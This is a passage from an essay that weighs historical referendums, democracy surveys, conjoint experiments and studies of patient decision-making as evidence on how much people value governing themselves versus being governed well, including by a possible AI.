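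For the argument about AI, though, it matters which interests people were defending when they resisted. Cohen includes autonomy among them, and what freed people did after emancipation is some evidence for this. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), estimated that the labour Black Southerners supplied fell by between 28 and 37 percent per head. Many freed families refused to work in supervised gangs and rented plots to farm for themselves, because they wanted control over their own working day. But they also wanted rest, and anyone released from forced labour would work less, so the figure doesn't measure how much they valued autonomy.

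People resist when something hurts them enough to be worth the risk. Hunger and whipping hurt a great deal. Being well governed by someone else may also be a real injury, but few people will face prison over it alone. Lawrence found that the demand for independence in the French empire stayed muted where France granted equality. So Cohen's mechanism probably responds to both welfare and authorship, but it weakens as treatment improves, and a benevolent ruler would meet the least resistance of all. It also works badly for people who can't resist, such as the most severely disabled residents of institutions, who depended on parents and lawyers to fight for them.

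Resistance is also an unreliable sign of injustice. White Southerners resisted Black citizenship violently for years after the Civil War, and helped bring down the governments that protected it. Cohen can rightly say that their interest in ruling others deserved no weight, but he has to know that from moral argument, not from the fact that they resisted.

### Giving way and approving afterwards

Reflection by the people in power probably contributed most to women's suffrage and informed consent, where men and judges could have held out much longer without losing much. It also seems to have helped considerably to close institutions for people with intellectual disabilities, but much less to empty psychiatric hospitals. It was one of several causes of the end of empire, where it worked largely by making force harder to justify and therefore more burdensome to use. It contributed least to the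 fall of autocracies, where the crowds did most of the thinking that mattered. The documents suggest that they were thinking about bread and wages as well as rights.

The reasons those in power gave way don't settle why people approve of the changes now. Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974 because its officers were tired of fighting in Africa, and West Germany and Japan became democracies under occupation by the armies that had defeated them. Citizens of all three countries still came to value democracy. People can acquire an institution by accident and keep it for good reasons, so the approval of later generations is separate evidence.

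The obvious weakness of this evidence is that people tend to approve of whatever they grew up with. Most Britons in 1900 approved of the empire. West Germans and Japanese also got rich under their new constitutions, so their approval could as easily be gratitude for good government as attachment to self-government. Cases in which people had to choose between good government and self-government would help distinguish these explanations.

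## Votes and polls in which self-rule and good government came apart

The argument about AI depends on a choice between governing oneself and letting someone trustworthy govern better. No electorate has had exactly that choice, but some have come fairly close, voting on whether to leave a ruler who treated them well, to give up a separate state, or to accept independence from a colonial power that was willing to go. The last column of the table gives the explanation that each result favours at face value.

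| Vote | Options | Turnout | Result | Explanation favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, August 1905 | End the union with Sweden, or keep it | 85% | 99.95% to end it | Authorship or standing |
| Iceland, May 1944 | End the union with Denmark, or keep it | 98% | Over 98% to end it | Authorship or standing |
| Faroe Islands, September 1946 | Independence, or union with Denmark | 68% | 50.7% for independence | None clearly |
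| Newfoundland, June 1948 | Self-government, joining Canada, or an appointed commission | 88% | 44.6%, 41.1% and 14.3% | Authorship |
| Newfoundland, July 1948 | Joining Canada, or self-government | 85% | 52.3% for Canada | Standing |
| Malta, February 1956 | Integration with Britain, or not | 59% | 77% for integration | Standing |
| Guinea, September 1958 | Independence, or the French Community | 85% | 95% for independence | Authorship or standing |
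| Ivory Coast, September 1958 | Independence, or the French Community | 98% | 99.99% for the Community | None clearly |
| Bermuda, August 1995 | Independence, or remaining British | 59% | 74% against independence | Bad rule |
| Tokelau, February 2006 | Self-government in free association with New Zealand, or not | 95% | 60% for, two-thirds needed | Authorship |
| Tokelau, October 2007 | The same | 88% | 64% for, two-thirds needed | Authorship |
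| New Caledonia, November 2018 | Independence, or remaining French | 81% | 56.7% against independence | Differs by community |
| New Caledonia, October 2020 | The same | 86% | 53.3% against independence | Differs by community |
| New Caledonia, December 2021 | The same | 44% | 96.5% against independence | None, because of a boycott |

### Leaving a mild ruler

Norway kept its own constitution, parliament and government throughout its union with Sweden, which began in 1814. The two countries shared a king and a foreign service run from Stockholm. Norwegians wanted their own consuls to look after their large merchant fleet, but the king refused to approve them. The Norwegian parliament declared the union over in June 1905, and in August 368,208 men voted to confirm this and 184 against. Women could not vote, so campaigners collected more than 240,000 signatures from women in support.

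Sweden had not plundered Norway or treated Norwegians as incapable, so neither bad rule nor a false claim of incompetence explains much of Norway's wish to leave the union. Norwegians objected partly because their shipowners had different interests from Swedish ones, but mostly because Norway was the junior partner. In November, 79 percent of voters chose to offer the throne to a Danish prince, who had insisted on a vote before he would accept. They evidently didn't mind a foreign king if they had picked him. The margin in the August vote on leaving the union exaggerates how united they were. Sweden had not yet recognised the break and war was possible, so a vote for the union would have looked like siding with Sweden.

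Iceland had been a sovereign state since 1918, though it shared Denmark's king and Denmark conducted its foreign policy. Icelanders took over both functions after Germany occupied Denmark in 1940, so their 1944 vote made an existing separation permanent, and they gave up almost nothing by it. Two years later the Faroese voted on leaving the same mild ruler and split almost evenly, 5,660 to 5,499, with the spoiled ballots exceeding the margin. The speaker of their parliament declared independence, the Danish king dissolved the parliament, and parties that favoured the union won the new election. The islands got home rule in 1948. With about 30,000 people, the Faroes would have found a separate state harder to run than Iceland did, and many voters seem to have thought self-rule not worth the trouble.

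Scotland and Quebec are better tests of the standing explanation, because Scots and Quebecers already had equal citizenship and had supplied several prime ministers. Both campaigns lost, but 44.7 percent of Scottish voters still chose independence in 2014, and 49.4 percent of Quebec voters chose sovereignty in 1995. People who only wanted equality would have had little reason to vote this way. But many French-speaking Quebecers remembered being poorer than their English-speaking neighbours, and the Scottish campaign promised that independence would make Scots better off.

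### Newfoundland without a parliament

Newfoundland is the best case of self-governing people who accepted rule by outsiders in the hope of better administration. In 1933 it was a British dominion of fewer than 300,000 people, with collapsing fish prices and about $100 million of debt that it could not service. A British royal commission under Lord Amulree largely blamed corrupt and wasteful politicians, and recommended suspending self-government in return for British help with the debt. The prime minister, Frederick Alderdice, had promised to consult voters before any such change, but the legislature agreed to it without asking them. London appointed a governor and six commissioners, three from Britain and three from Newfoundland, who ran the country from February 1934.

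The commissioners improved health services and administration but could not end the Depression. The Second World War then brought jobs, budget surpluses, and American and Canadian bases. When Newfoundlanders voted in June 1948, they had lived under unelected government for 14 years, and the second half of that period had been fairly prosperous. They could vote to keep the commission for another five years, return to self-government or join Canada. Only 22,311 people, about one in seven, chose the commission.

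This counts in favor of authorship, because most voters wanted a government they could elect even though the appointed one had become tolerable. But Canada paid family allowances and old-age pensions that Newfoundland could not match, so voters who cared only about money also had a reason to reject the commission. In the July run-off, the vote for Canada rose by about 14,000 and the vote for self-government by only about 2,000, so most commission supporters who voted again probably chose Canada.

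As part of Canada, Newfoundlanders could elect a provincial legislature and members of the federal parliament. Reformers in the French empire had asked to share power with France in a similar way. The 47.7 percent who voted for separate self-government were turning down the allowances, which suggests that many of them valued self-government for its own sake, though some hoped for a profitable trade agreement with the United States.

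### Joining, staying and being outvoted

In 1956, Maltese voters approved a plan to give Malta three seats in the British House of Commons while keeping its own parliament for most local matters. Dom Mintoff, the Labour prime minister, wanted Maltese workers to have British wages and social benefits. The opposition Nationalists boycotted the vote, so the yes votes came from only 44 percent of registered voters. Britain baulked at the cost, the plan collapsed, and Mintoff began demanding independence. In 1964, 54.5 percent approved a constitution for an independent Malta, on an 80 percent turnout. Mintoff's party wanted independence but opposed the constitution's terms. The sequence resembles Lawrence's account of the French empire, in which people turned to independence after France refused them equality.

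In September 1958, France asked many colonies on the same day whether to join the French Community, and only Guinea chose independence. The votes resemble a natural experiment, but they are better evidence of the influence of parties and officials than of what individual voters wanted. In Ivory Coast, where Houphouët-Boigny wanted to stay with France, the official count was 1,595,238 to 216 in favor of the Community. In Niger, the governing Sawaba party campaigned for independence, while French officials and many chiefs worked against it. About 78 percent voted for the Community, on a turnout of 37 percent. Guineans also voted as their governing party told them to, and Touré had settled on that advice only two weeks earlier. They did accept hardship for independence, because France withdrew its officials and cut off aid almost at once.

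Bermudians voted against independence in 1995. They were refusing a small addition to the self-government they already had, though the vote is often taken as a preference for colonial rule. Their elected government already set taxes and made most laws, and Britain was mainly responsible for defence, foreign affairs and internal security. The main opposition party had long favoured independence but urged its supporters to stay at home because it wanted a general election to decide the matter.

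Tokelau, three Pacific atolls with about 1,500 people, voted twice on self-government. Majorities supported it both times, but it needed two-thirds, and the second vote fell 16 short. New Zealand supported the change and would have kept paying most of the islands' budget, and islanders would have kept their New Zealand citizenship. Some still feared that New Zealand would gradually lose interest in them, and village councils already ran most of daily life. New Zealand was a good ruler willing to leave, and the islanders were more willing to take over than the outcome suggests.

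New Caledonia voted on independence three times under a 1998 agreement. Its indigenous Kanak people, about two-fifths of the population, mostly supported independence, while most people of European descent opposed it. The pro-independence parties boycotted the third vote after France refused to postpone it while Kanak communities were mourning their dead from Covid-19, so its result doesn't show what Kanaks wanted. In the first two votes, Kanaks strongly supported independence even though they were French citizens who could vote. This favours authorship or standing as explanations, but Kanaks also had old grievances about land and poverty.

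The dispute over who may vote turned violent in May 2024, when riots broke out over a French plan to let more recent residents vote in provincial elections. French and local leaders signed an accord at Bougival in July 2025 that would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within France, but the main independence coalition, the FLNKS, rejected it the next month. *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), published in the Basque nationalist weekly *Enbata*, describes a possible third camp that wants independence in association with France and could include two parties that left the FLNKS after the riots.

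One of those parties decided in August 2026 that the accord was over, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026), but it wants to keep the Caledonian nationality and wider powers that the accord promised. After provincial elections in June, the loyalists had allied with the non-aligned party Éveil océanien. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Comment l’Éveil océanien et Les Loyalistes-Le Rassemblement ont trouvé un accord* (2026) reports that the partners agreed to set aside their differences over the territory's status and focus on social needs and the economy.

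### Money, neighbours and electorates

Subsidies give people a reason to stay other than liking outside rule. In September 2026 France announced more than 60 billion Pacific francs, about €500 million, for 2026 and 2027 for New Caledonia, which has about 265,000 people. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Un nouveau contrat financier 2027-2031 conclu d’ici la fin de l’année* (2026) reports that France was also offering a further contract until 2031. But a voter who stays for the money has shown that independence is worth less to her than the subsidy. Such choices are useful evidence about how much people value independence on top of local self-government, but weaker evidence about how much they would want to keep a vote if they had no other.

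Fear of a neighbour can lead people to prefer outside rule. In 1967 Gibraltarians voted 12,138 to 44 to keep their link with Britain rather than join Spain, which was then a dictatorship. In 1974 most voters on Mayotte chose to stay French, partly because they feared domination by the larger Comoro Islands, while the other islands voted overwhelmingly for independence. People may keep more control over their lives under a distant ruler who mostly leaves them alone than under a nearby one who wants to govern them.

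The make-up of the electorate can matter more than what any group thinks. In November 1964, 90.5 percent of Rhodesian voters supported independence, but black people, the overwhelming majority of the population, made up less than 15 percent of the electoral roll. White settlers were voting to govern themselves and to keep ruling everyone else. In New Caledonia, settlers and their descendants instead helped to defeat independence. In both places, one community could outvote another on who would govern them.

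The wording of the ballot also makes votes harder to interpret. In 1975 the United States asked Pacific islanders under its trusteeship to approve or reject each of several possible futures. In the four districts that later became the Federated States of Micronesia, independence, free association and the existing arrangement each won a majority. A ballot that forced voters to choose one would have made their preferences look much firmer.

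### Handing over power and getting it back

People who freely vote to be governed by others are still making their own choice, as a patient does when she lets someone else decide her treatment. So Malta's vote for integration is not evidence that Maltese people didn't care who made their decisions. But unlike the patient, who can normally change her mind, people who give up their institutions may have no way to get them back.

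John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up the very thing that gives others a reason to respect his choice. The reply that people make binding choices all the time, and that a promise nobody could rely on would be worthless, is more convincing for an individual than for a whole country. A permanent vote to hand power to a ruler also binds the minority who opposed it, and their grandchildren, who had no say. Even if the first generation governed itself by choosing a good ruler, later generations would inherit a ruler they hadn't chosen.

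Newfoundland shows how hard it can be to recover power even from a fairly decent ruler. Britain had promised to restore self-government when the island could support itself and its people asked for it. The budget was in surplus by the early 1940s, but the island had no legislature to make the request, and Britain did not hold a vote until 1948. Newfoundlanders had elected a convention in 1946 to recommend options for the ballot. It voted 29 to 16 against including union with Canada, but Britain added that option anyway, and voters chose it.

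Most other places that voted for dependence could still choose independence later. France's 1958 constitution let members of the French Community become independent, and nearly all of its African members had done so by the end of 1960. Bermudians and Tokelauans can vote again, and New Caledonians had three votes on independence. Even Newfoundland's union with Canada may be reversible, because Canada's Supreme Court held in 1998 that a clear vote for secession in Quebec would oblige the rest of the country to negotiate.

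In 2015 Australia announced that it would replace the legislature of Norfolk Island, an Australian territory in the Pacific, with a local council and provide more services from the mainland. The island government had been short of money for years, so there was a reasonable case that residents would benefit. In a non-binding vote that May, 624 residents said they should have the right to determine their political status and 266 said they should not. Australia went ahead. The electorate was tiny, but the result suggests that residents valued making the choice themselves, since someone could vote yes and still want Australia to take over.

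### Brexit and colonial nostalgia

In June 2016, 51.9 percent of British voters chose to leave the European Union, on a 72 percent turnout, although most economists had predicted that leaving would make the country poorer. Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer, polled 12,369 people after they had voted and asked for their main reason. Among Leave voters, 49 percent chose "the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK", a third chose control over immigration and borders, and 6 percent chose trade and the economy.

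This result is unusually direct support for the authorship explanation, though people picking from a list may prefer a principle to a complaint about immigrants. A commentary from the University of Birmingham argues that the slogan "Take Back Control" suggested "a sense of rightful ownership" but also attracted people who felt that politicians had let them down. It adds that voters in referendums respond only partly to the question on the ballot. Someone could sincerely want control as a way to lower immigration.

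In 2017 YouGov found that 61 percent of Leave voters thought Brexit was worth significant damage to the economy. Thirty-nine percent thought so even if they or members of their family lost their jobs, though few would have expected that to happen. In January 2025, 55 percent of the public told YouGov that Britain had been wrong to leave, and 30 percent that it had been right. Some older Leave voters had died by then, but seeing the results had also changed minds. If people valued self-rule whatever it produced, disappointing results should have mattered less.

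Jamaica is the usual example of colonial nostalgia. In a 2011 poll for the *Gleaner* newspaper, 60 percent of Jamaicans thought the country would be better off if it had remained a British colony, and 17 percent thought it would be worse off. The pollsters asked about results, not whether people wanted the British back, so the poll is weaker evidence than it first seems for the bad-rule explanation, on which people would miss British rule once their own governments disappointed them. A woman can think that her parents would have chosen her a better husband and still be glad that she chose her own. In a 2022 poll, 56 percent of Jamaicans wanted to remove the British monarch as head of state.

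### Elected governments, strong leaders and experts

In *Support for democracy in Africa*, Bratton and Mattes (2001) found from surveys in Ghana, Zambia and South Africa that people continued to support democracy even though they were discontented with what it had achieved. They concluded that some of this support was intrinsic, meaning that people valued democracy as an end in itself and not only for what it delivered. Approval still depended on performance, but more on whether governments secured basic political rights than on whether they delivered economic goods.

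This counts against the simplest bad-rule explanation, on which people want only material results. It does not establish authorship as the explanation, because political rights also protect people from abuse, and someone disappointed with elected leaders may remember that the unelected ones were worse. Attitudes also vary by region. Lu and Chu, in *Trading Democracy for Governance*, compared 72 societies and found that people in Asia and North Africa were the most willing to trade democratic principles for practical gains, while Americans and Latin Americans were the least willing. In many authoritarian societies, most people did not put democratic principles first.

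In polls on alternatives to democracy, people are more hostile to unchecked power than to unelected power. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 24 countries in 2023, 77 percent of people in the median country thought representative democracy was a good way to govern, but 58 percent also thought it would be good for experts, not elected officials, to decide what was best for the country. Only 26 percent approved of a strong leader who could ignore parliament and the courts. Many people must have approved of both elections and experts, and they may have pictured experts whom voters could still remove. At face value, though, the gap between support for experts and support for a strong leader favours the standing explanation.

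Afrobarometer's surveys of 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023 have a similar pattern. About 80 percent of people rejected one-man rule and 66 percent preferred democracy to any other system, yet 53 percent would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Those people valued elections partly as protection against bad rule, and were ready to look elsewhere for it when elections failed to provide it.

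### How much people would accept to give up elections

People can tell a pollster that they support democracy without giving anything up, so some political scientists ask them to choose between imaginary societies that differ in several ways at once. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, did this with about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each person saw seven pairs of societies, chose one from each pair and rated both. The researchers randomly varied whether there were free elections, the person's own income, the country's average income, public health insurance, inequality, and whether effort or connections helped people get ahead.

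Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised a society's rating. They then calculated the price of elections as

price of free elections = effect of free elections ÷ effect of one extra average income.

The average person would accept a society without free elections only in exchange for extra income worth 168 percent of the national average income in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France. To give up public health insurance, people needed only 65 percent in Brazil and 54 percent in the United States, but 200 percent in France, nearly as much as for elections.

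The high prices are less certain than they look. The societies offered personal incomes between 0.8 and 1.25 times the national average, so nobody saw an offer to triple their income. The researchers assumed that each extra unit of income would have the same effect far beyond that range. If extra money matters less as people get richer, the true price could be even higher. But people may respond differently to an enormous raise than to a small one.

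Adserà and colleagues also estimated which societies a majority would choose. All else equal, about 75 percent of people would choose elections. In France, a slight majority preferred an unelected government when only that government provided public health care and rewarded effort over connections. A majority of Brazilians would prefer it only if it also brought more equality and incomes 200 percent higher, and Americans would require even more money. The French result matters most for the argument about AI, because an ordinary competent government could provide both public health care and rewards for effort. But that result rests on noisy estimates for each person. The same estimates imply that about 40 percent of French respondents would dislike living in a richer country and being richer themselves, which is hard to believe.

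*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adserà, Arenas and Boix, 2026) reports a follow-up survey in eight countries that added personal safety and offered a much wider range of incomes. Free elections raised the chance that someone would choose a society by 49 percentage points in Argentina, about 25 in the United States, Mexico and South Africa, 15 in Singapore, 10 in urban India and 9 in urban China. For Chinese respondents, an extra quarter to a third of the average income made up for losing elections. The paper's figures for the extra income Americans would need range from about one to about three times the average.

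People in all eight countries valued income and safety roughly the same amount, but how much they valued elections depended much more on where they lived. Differences between countries accounted for more than half of the variation Adserà and colleagues could explain in how people valued elections, compared with about a quarter for income and safety. This is a problem for the view that ideal reflection would lead everyone to insist on self-government. Perhaps Chinese respondents have had less chance to think about elections, or were careful about what they told a survey. But Americans may value elections so highly because they grew up hearing them praised, and we can't tell from the experiment whether a preference is a considered view or a habit.

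Respondents may also have valued elections as protection against bad government. A society without free elections sounds like a dictatorship, where a sensible person would worry about censorship, corruption and what the next ruler might do. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) dealt with part of this problem by describing civil liberties, limits on the leader's power, corruption and the treatment of minorities separately. About 1,000 people in each of Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States chose which of two countries they would rather be born and grow up in.

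Chu and colleagues found that people were 14 to 21 percentage points less likely to choose a country when a coup, hereditary rule, unelected elites or unfair elections replaced free and fair elections. Being poorer than most people and severe repression of speech and protest each lowered the chance by about 12 points. People generally preferred a poorer life with free elections to a richer one without them. Safety was the exception, since they generally preferred a very safe country without elections to a very dangerous one with them.

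These results support authorship more than the earlier experiments, because people wanted elections even when corruption and repression were described identically. They also differ from the 2026 findings. Chu and colleagues found only small differences between countries, with India close to the others, whereas Indians in the later experiment cared much less about elections than Americans did. The alternatives to elections may explain some of this, because a military coup sounds worse than "no free elections". Respondents in both experiments also had to guess whether a good government would stay good once nobody could vote it out.

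## Surveys and trials of control in medicine and care

Patients have to guess less than people who compare imaginary societies, because most patients have met the doctor who would decide for them. But their views on control mostly concern individual authorship, and a patient who dislikes her doctor can usually find another.

### What doctors told cancer patients

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken published a survey of 219 doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago. Ninety percent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* (Aljubran, 2010) cites a 1960 survey of 5,000 doctors, in which only 16 percent said they always told patients the diagnosis.

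Many doctors feared that telling patients their diagnosis would take away their hope. Tomori, Angelos and Bennett, in *Communication*, repeat one doctor's story about a patient who seemed healthy until he learned his diagnosis, then lost interest in life and soon died. Most of the doctors Oken surveyed said that experience had taught them to keep quiet, but their answers to his other questions suggested that they had made up their minds beforehand, for emotional and personal reasons.

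For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital in 1977. Of the 264 who replied, 97 percent preferred to tell patients they had cancer. Doctors who favoured telling may have been more likely to reply, but that can't explain the whole change. Even if everyone who didn't reply had opposed telling, 37 percent of the staff would have favoured it, compared with at most 10 percent of Oken's doctors.

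In a 1950 study that Tomori and colleagues describe, 89 percent of 100 cancer patients and 82 percent of 100 other patients already said they would rather know if they had cancer. Support for disclosure was lower among the general public. In three national surveys that Aljubran reports, 63 percent of Americans in 1948, 64 percent in 1955 and 60 percent in 1962 clearly said that doctors should tell people with cancer their diagnosis.

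The difference may arise because the patients were asked about themselves and the public was asked about somebody else. Aljubran found a similar gap in Saudi Arabia. In one small survey, 113 of 114 cancer patients wanted to know everything about their illness, but in another, only 51 percent of people attending hospitals would tell the patient rather than the family about an incurable cancer. People seem more willing to accept paternalism towards others than towards themselves.

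There are several explanations for why doctors changed so quickly. Aljubran mentions the Nuremberg trials, the movements for the rights of women and consumers, and a growing belief among doctors that patients who understand their treatment are more likely to follow it. He also mentions better treatment, since a cancer diagnosis no longer always meant death once surgeons and radiologists could cure more cancers, and doctors had more to discuss with patients. LSU Law's *Changing Values* emphasises lawsuits by patients who had not heard about the risks of their treatment. *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?* calls the causes "notoriously difficult to pin-point", which seems right.

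How much the doctors reflected is also unclear. Those in the later survey gave more weight to their medical school and hospital training than Oken's had, and they thought research was less likely to change their minds. Both groups cited clinical experience above all, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still acting on "emotion-laden personal conviction" rather than on studies of what happened to patients who were told. The profession seems to have absorbed the new norm more than reasoned its way to it. The norm may still be good, and the judges, lawyers and patients who pressed for it may have thought harder than the doctors.

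### Information, options and the last word

A patient who knows her diagnosis can still leave the choice of treatment to her doctor. In the 2002 General Social Survey, a survey of a representative sample of American adults, 2,765 people answered questions about different parts of a medical decision. Ninety-six percent wanted their doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion. But 44 percent preferred to rely on doctors for medical knowledge rather than look for it themselves, and 52 percent preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Since the 96 percent and the 52 percent must overlap, at least 48 percent of the sample wanted a doctor who offered choices and asked their opinion but made the final decision.

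The desire for medical information and the desire to make medical decisions seem to be separate. American researchers who measured both in the 1980s found a correlation of only 0.09. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues, 2004) reports questionnaire responses from 246 registered voters in Tokyo. Of those who wanted to hear a cancer diagnosis in full and without delay, 70 percent would still accept the doctor's discretion about telling them.

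Patients also distinguish between technical questions and questions about what matters to them. In *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?*, 300 patients at a Toronto hospital said who should solve the medical problem and who should choose among the possible outcomes. They overwhelmingly wanted the doctor to solve the problem, alone or with them, but most wanted a part in choosing the outcome. They accepted that the doctor was more competent but did not conclude that the doctor should decide everything. However, nobody asked them about a doctor who knew their values perfectly.

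The best-known evidence that patients want less control comes from Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan (1992), who interviewed 436 people newly diagnosed with cancer and 482 members of the public in Canada. Each person ranked cards describing roles that ranged from choosing the treatment alone to leaving the choice entirely to the doctor. Of the public, 64 percent thought they would want to choose their own treatment if they got cancer, but 59 percent of the patients wanted the doctor to choose.

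Later surveys have tended to find more interest in shared decisions. Chewning, Bylund and colleagues (2012), in *Patient preferences for shared decisions*, reviewed 115 studies from 1980 to 2007. Most patients preferred to share decisions with their doctors in half of the studies published before 2000, and in 71 percent of those published later. The results also depended on how researchers measured preferences. A patient who wants her doctor to decide after hearing her views counts as "passive" on some scales, although she may consider that sharing the decision.

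Whether this counts against the authorship explanation depends on what patients think they are giving up. About half of Americans would not want authorship in medicine if it required them to make every important decision themselves. But delegating is itself a choice, and a patient can usually refuse what the doctor proposes. *Shared decision making in surgery*, a review of patients' and surgeons' preferences, describes women with breast cancer who wanted guidance because they did not trust their own judgement. They said that discussing the operation, and being able to refuse it, made them feel that they owned decisions the surgeon had made.

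Many patients therefore appear to want a doctor who decides with their permission. This is a weaker demand than wanting to decide themselves, and an AI could meet it by asking permission. Most of these surveys didn't test this demand directly, because hardly any patients were asked how they would feel about a doctor who chose well but never consulted them.

A right to refuse treatment may also be less useful in practice than in principle. In one American survey of mostly well-educated adults, 93 percent could imagine asking their doctor questions about a treatment, but only 14 percent could imagine telling the doctor they disagreed. If patients rarely expect to use this right, either they value it for its own sake or they haven't thought much about whether it would help them.

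### Illness, experience and trust

The same person can want control over one decision and not over another. *Preferred problem solving and decision-making role in fertility treatment among women* covers 246 women who had been through an unsuccessful cycle of in vitro fertilisation. Only 2 percent wanted to hand over decisions about fertility treatment entirely, but 41 percent would hand over decisions about chest pain entirely. Chest pain may be an emergency, which leaves less time to think. These women also knew a great deal about fertility treatment, and whether to keep trying for a child depends heavily on what someone wants from life.

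Severity alone does not predict how much control patients want. High blood pressure is rarely an emergency, yet 60 percent of the 304 patients surveyed in *The role of medication timing and patient involvement in adherence to treatment* (2025) wanted a passive role. Kidney transplant recipients whose transplants were working badly had much more at stake, but only 8 percent of those in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (2026) wanted a passive role. Perhaps years of living with a transplant had taught them to manage their illness. Stress incontinence is unpleasant but not dangerous, and about half the women with it in *Shared Decision-Making (SDM) for Female SUI* (2025) wanted to decide for themselves once a doctor had informed them.

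| People asked | Number | Patient decides | Shared | Doctor decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women after failed IVF, about fertility treatment | 246 | 4% | 91% | 2% |
| The same women, about chest pain | 246 | 0.4% | 57% | 41% |
| Patients with high blood pressure | 304 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| Kidney transplant recipients | 71 | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Women with stress incontinence | 124 | 52% | 40% | 9% |

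The categories don't match exactly across studies, and most of the samples are small, but larger studies have found a similar spread. Arora and McHorney (2000), in *Patient Preferences for Medical Decision Making*, found that 69 percent of 2,197 Americans with chronic illnesses preferred to leave medical decisions to their doctors.

Patients may also not want to be responsible for a choice between bad options. Keating, Landrum and Arora (2010) found that cancer patients reported that doctors had more control over decisions when a treatment would not cure them or when no evidence supported it. The researchers suggest that these patients did not want the responsibility. But the patients were describing what had happened, not what they had wanted, so doctors may have taken over instead.

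Younger and better-educated patients, and women, fairly consistently want a more active part in decisions about their care, according to *Patients' preference for involvement in medical decision making* (2006). This gives some support to the idea that people want more control as they learn more. Experience of illness seems to have the opposite effect. In *Management preferences in stage I non-seminomatous germ cell tumours of the testis*, doctors, medical students and firemen rarely chose to let the doctor decide how to treat testicular cancer. Men who had the disease often did, including some who had already been through one of the treatments. Neither a medical student nor a former patient is clearly closer to idealized reflection, because the student knows more medicine and the patient knows more about what it is like to choose.

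Views on who should decide also vary by culture. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward* (1995) describes a survey in which most African American and European American respondents favoured leaving decisions to the patient, while Korean Americans and Mexican Americans were more likely to want the family to decide about life support. Family decisions are hard to class as either individual or collective authorship. A patient who sees herself mainly as a member of a family may feel that she has a part in her children's decision, or she may have learned not to expect one.

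Trust is the most important influence for the argument about AI. A review of older people with early cancer, *Treatment decision-making and quality of life versus length of life preferences* (2025), reports that patients were more likely to be passive if they trusted their doctors' opinions. *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction* covers 13,902 admissions to a Chicago hospital, and raises the possibility that dissatisfaction or distrust is part of the reason some patients want a say in decisions. If so, people want control partly as a defence against bad doctors, as the bad-rule explanation would predict, and they would want less control over decisions made by a doctor or an AI that had earned their trust.

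But some patients may defer for reasons other than trust. The researchers who studied testicular cancer could not tell whether the men deferred out of trust or because patients are used to being submissive. In one of the studies of older people, 78 percent felt they had no choice about treatment, and people who expect no choice may say they don't want one.

Comparing what patients wanted with what they got helps a little. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, found that on average only about 60 percent of patients had the role they preferred, and that the rest had generally wanted more of a say. In *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference*, people starting treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer, most often wanted to decide together with a doctor, but most often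 left everything to the doctor.

*Most cancer patients prefer shared decision making* reports on a larger American study of 5,315 people with lung or colorectal cancer, led by Kenneth Kehl. Patients rated their care lower when the doctor had controlled the decision, whatever role they had said they preferred. Some who asked the doctor to decide may therefore have wanted more involvement than they admitted. Alternatively, patients whose care went badly may have remembered the decision as the doctor's.

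The evidence so far concerns decisions about a patient's own body. People ask for less control over health policy. *Participation preferences of health service users in health care decision‐making* reports that most research finds the public wants to be consulted but is content for doctors, experts or elected politicians to decide. This is only weak evidence that people lack a strong wish to make policy collectively, because voters can still remove the politicians.

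### Cash in place of services

Surveys record what people say they want. In two large trials, researchers randomly assigned some disabled and older people to control the money spent on their care and observed the results.

The American trial, Cash and Counseling, began in the late 1990s in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey. More than 6,500 people who qualified for help at home through Medicaid volunteered to take part. Half kept getting care from agencies, which chose the workers and their hours. The other half could receive a monthly allowance of roughly what their agency care would have cost. They could use it to hire their own helpers, including most relatives, or to buy equipment such as a microwave or a ramp. Counsellors helped them plan their spending, and bookkeepers could handle the payroll. Anyone who could not manage the allowance could appoint a representative, usually a family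 member.

Barbara Carlson and colleagues reported in *Effects of Cash and Counseling on Personal Care and Well-Being* (2007) that, after nine months, people in the allowance group were more satisfied with their care and had fewer unmet needs in nearly every state and age group. They were no more likely to be injured or to have other health problems, although critics had worried that untrained relatives would neglect them. Many were also more satisfied with how they were spending their lives. The exception was older people in Florida, for whom the programme made little difference because so few of them received the allowance.

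These results are a poor measure of how much people value control, for two reasons. Everyone in the trial had volunteered for a chance to manage their own care, so most people who would have disliked doing so were not included. People with the allowance also received more care. Agencies were short of workers, especially in Arkansas, and often failed to supply the hours they had promised, while someone with an allowance could pay a daughter or neighbour to come. In the first year, Medicaid spent about twice as much per person on personal care for the Arkansas allowance group as for the comparison group. A better agency might have produced much of the same improvement without giving people more control.

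The English individual budgets pilot ran in 13 local authorities between 2005 and 2007. Caroline Glendinning and colleagues (2008) interviewed 959 people about six months after random assignment. Those offered a budget learned how much money was available for their support, planned how to use it, and could take it as cash or have someone else manage it. They felt more in control of their daily lives than people who received conventional services, and the cost was about the same. But the two groups did not differ overall in psychological well-being.

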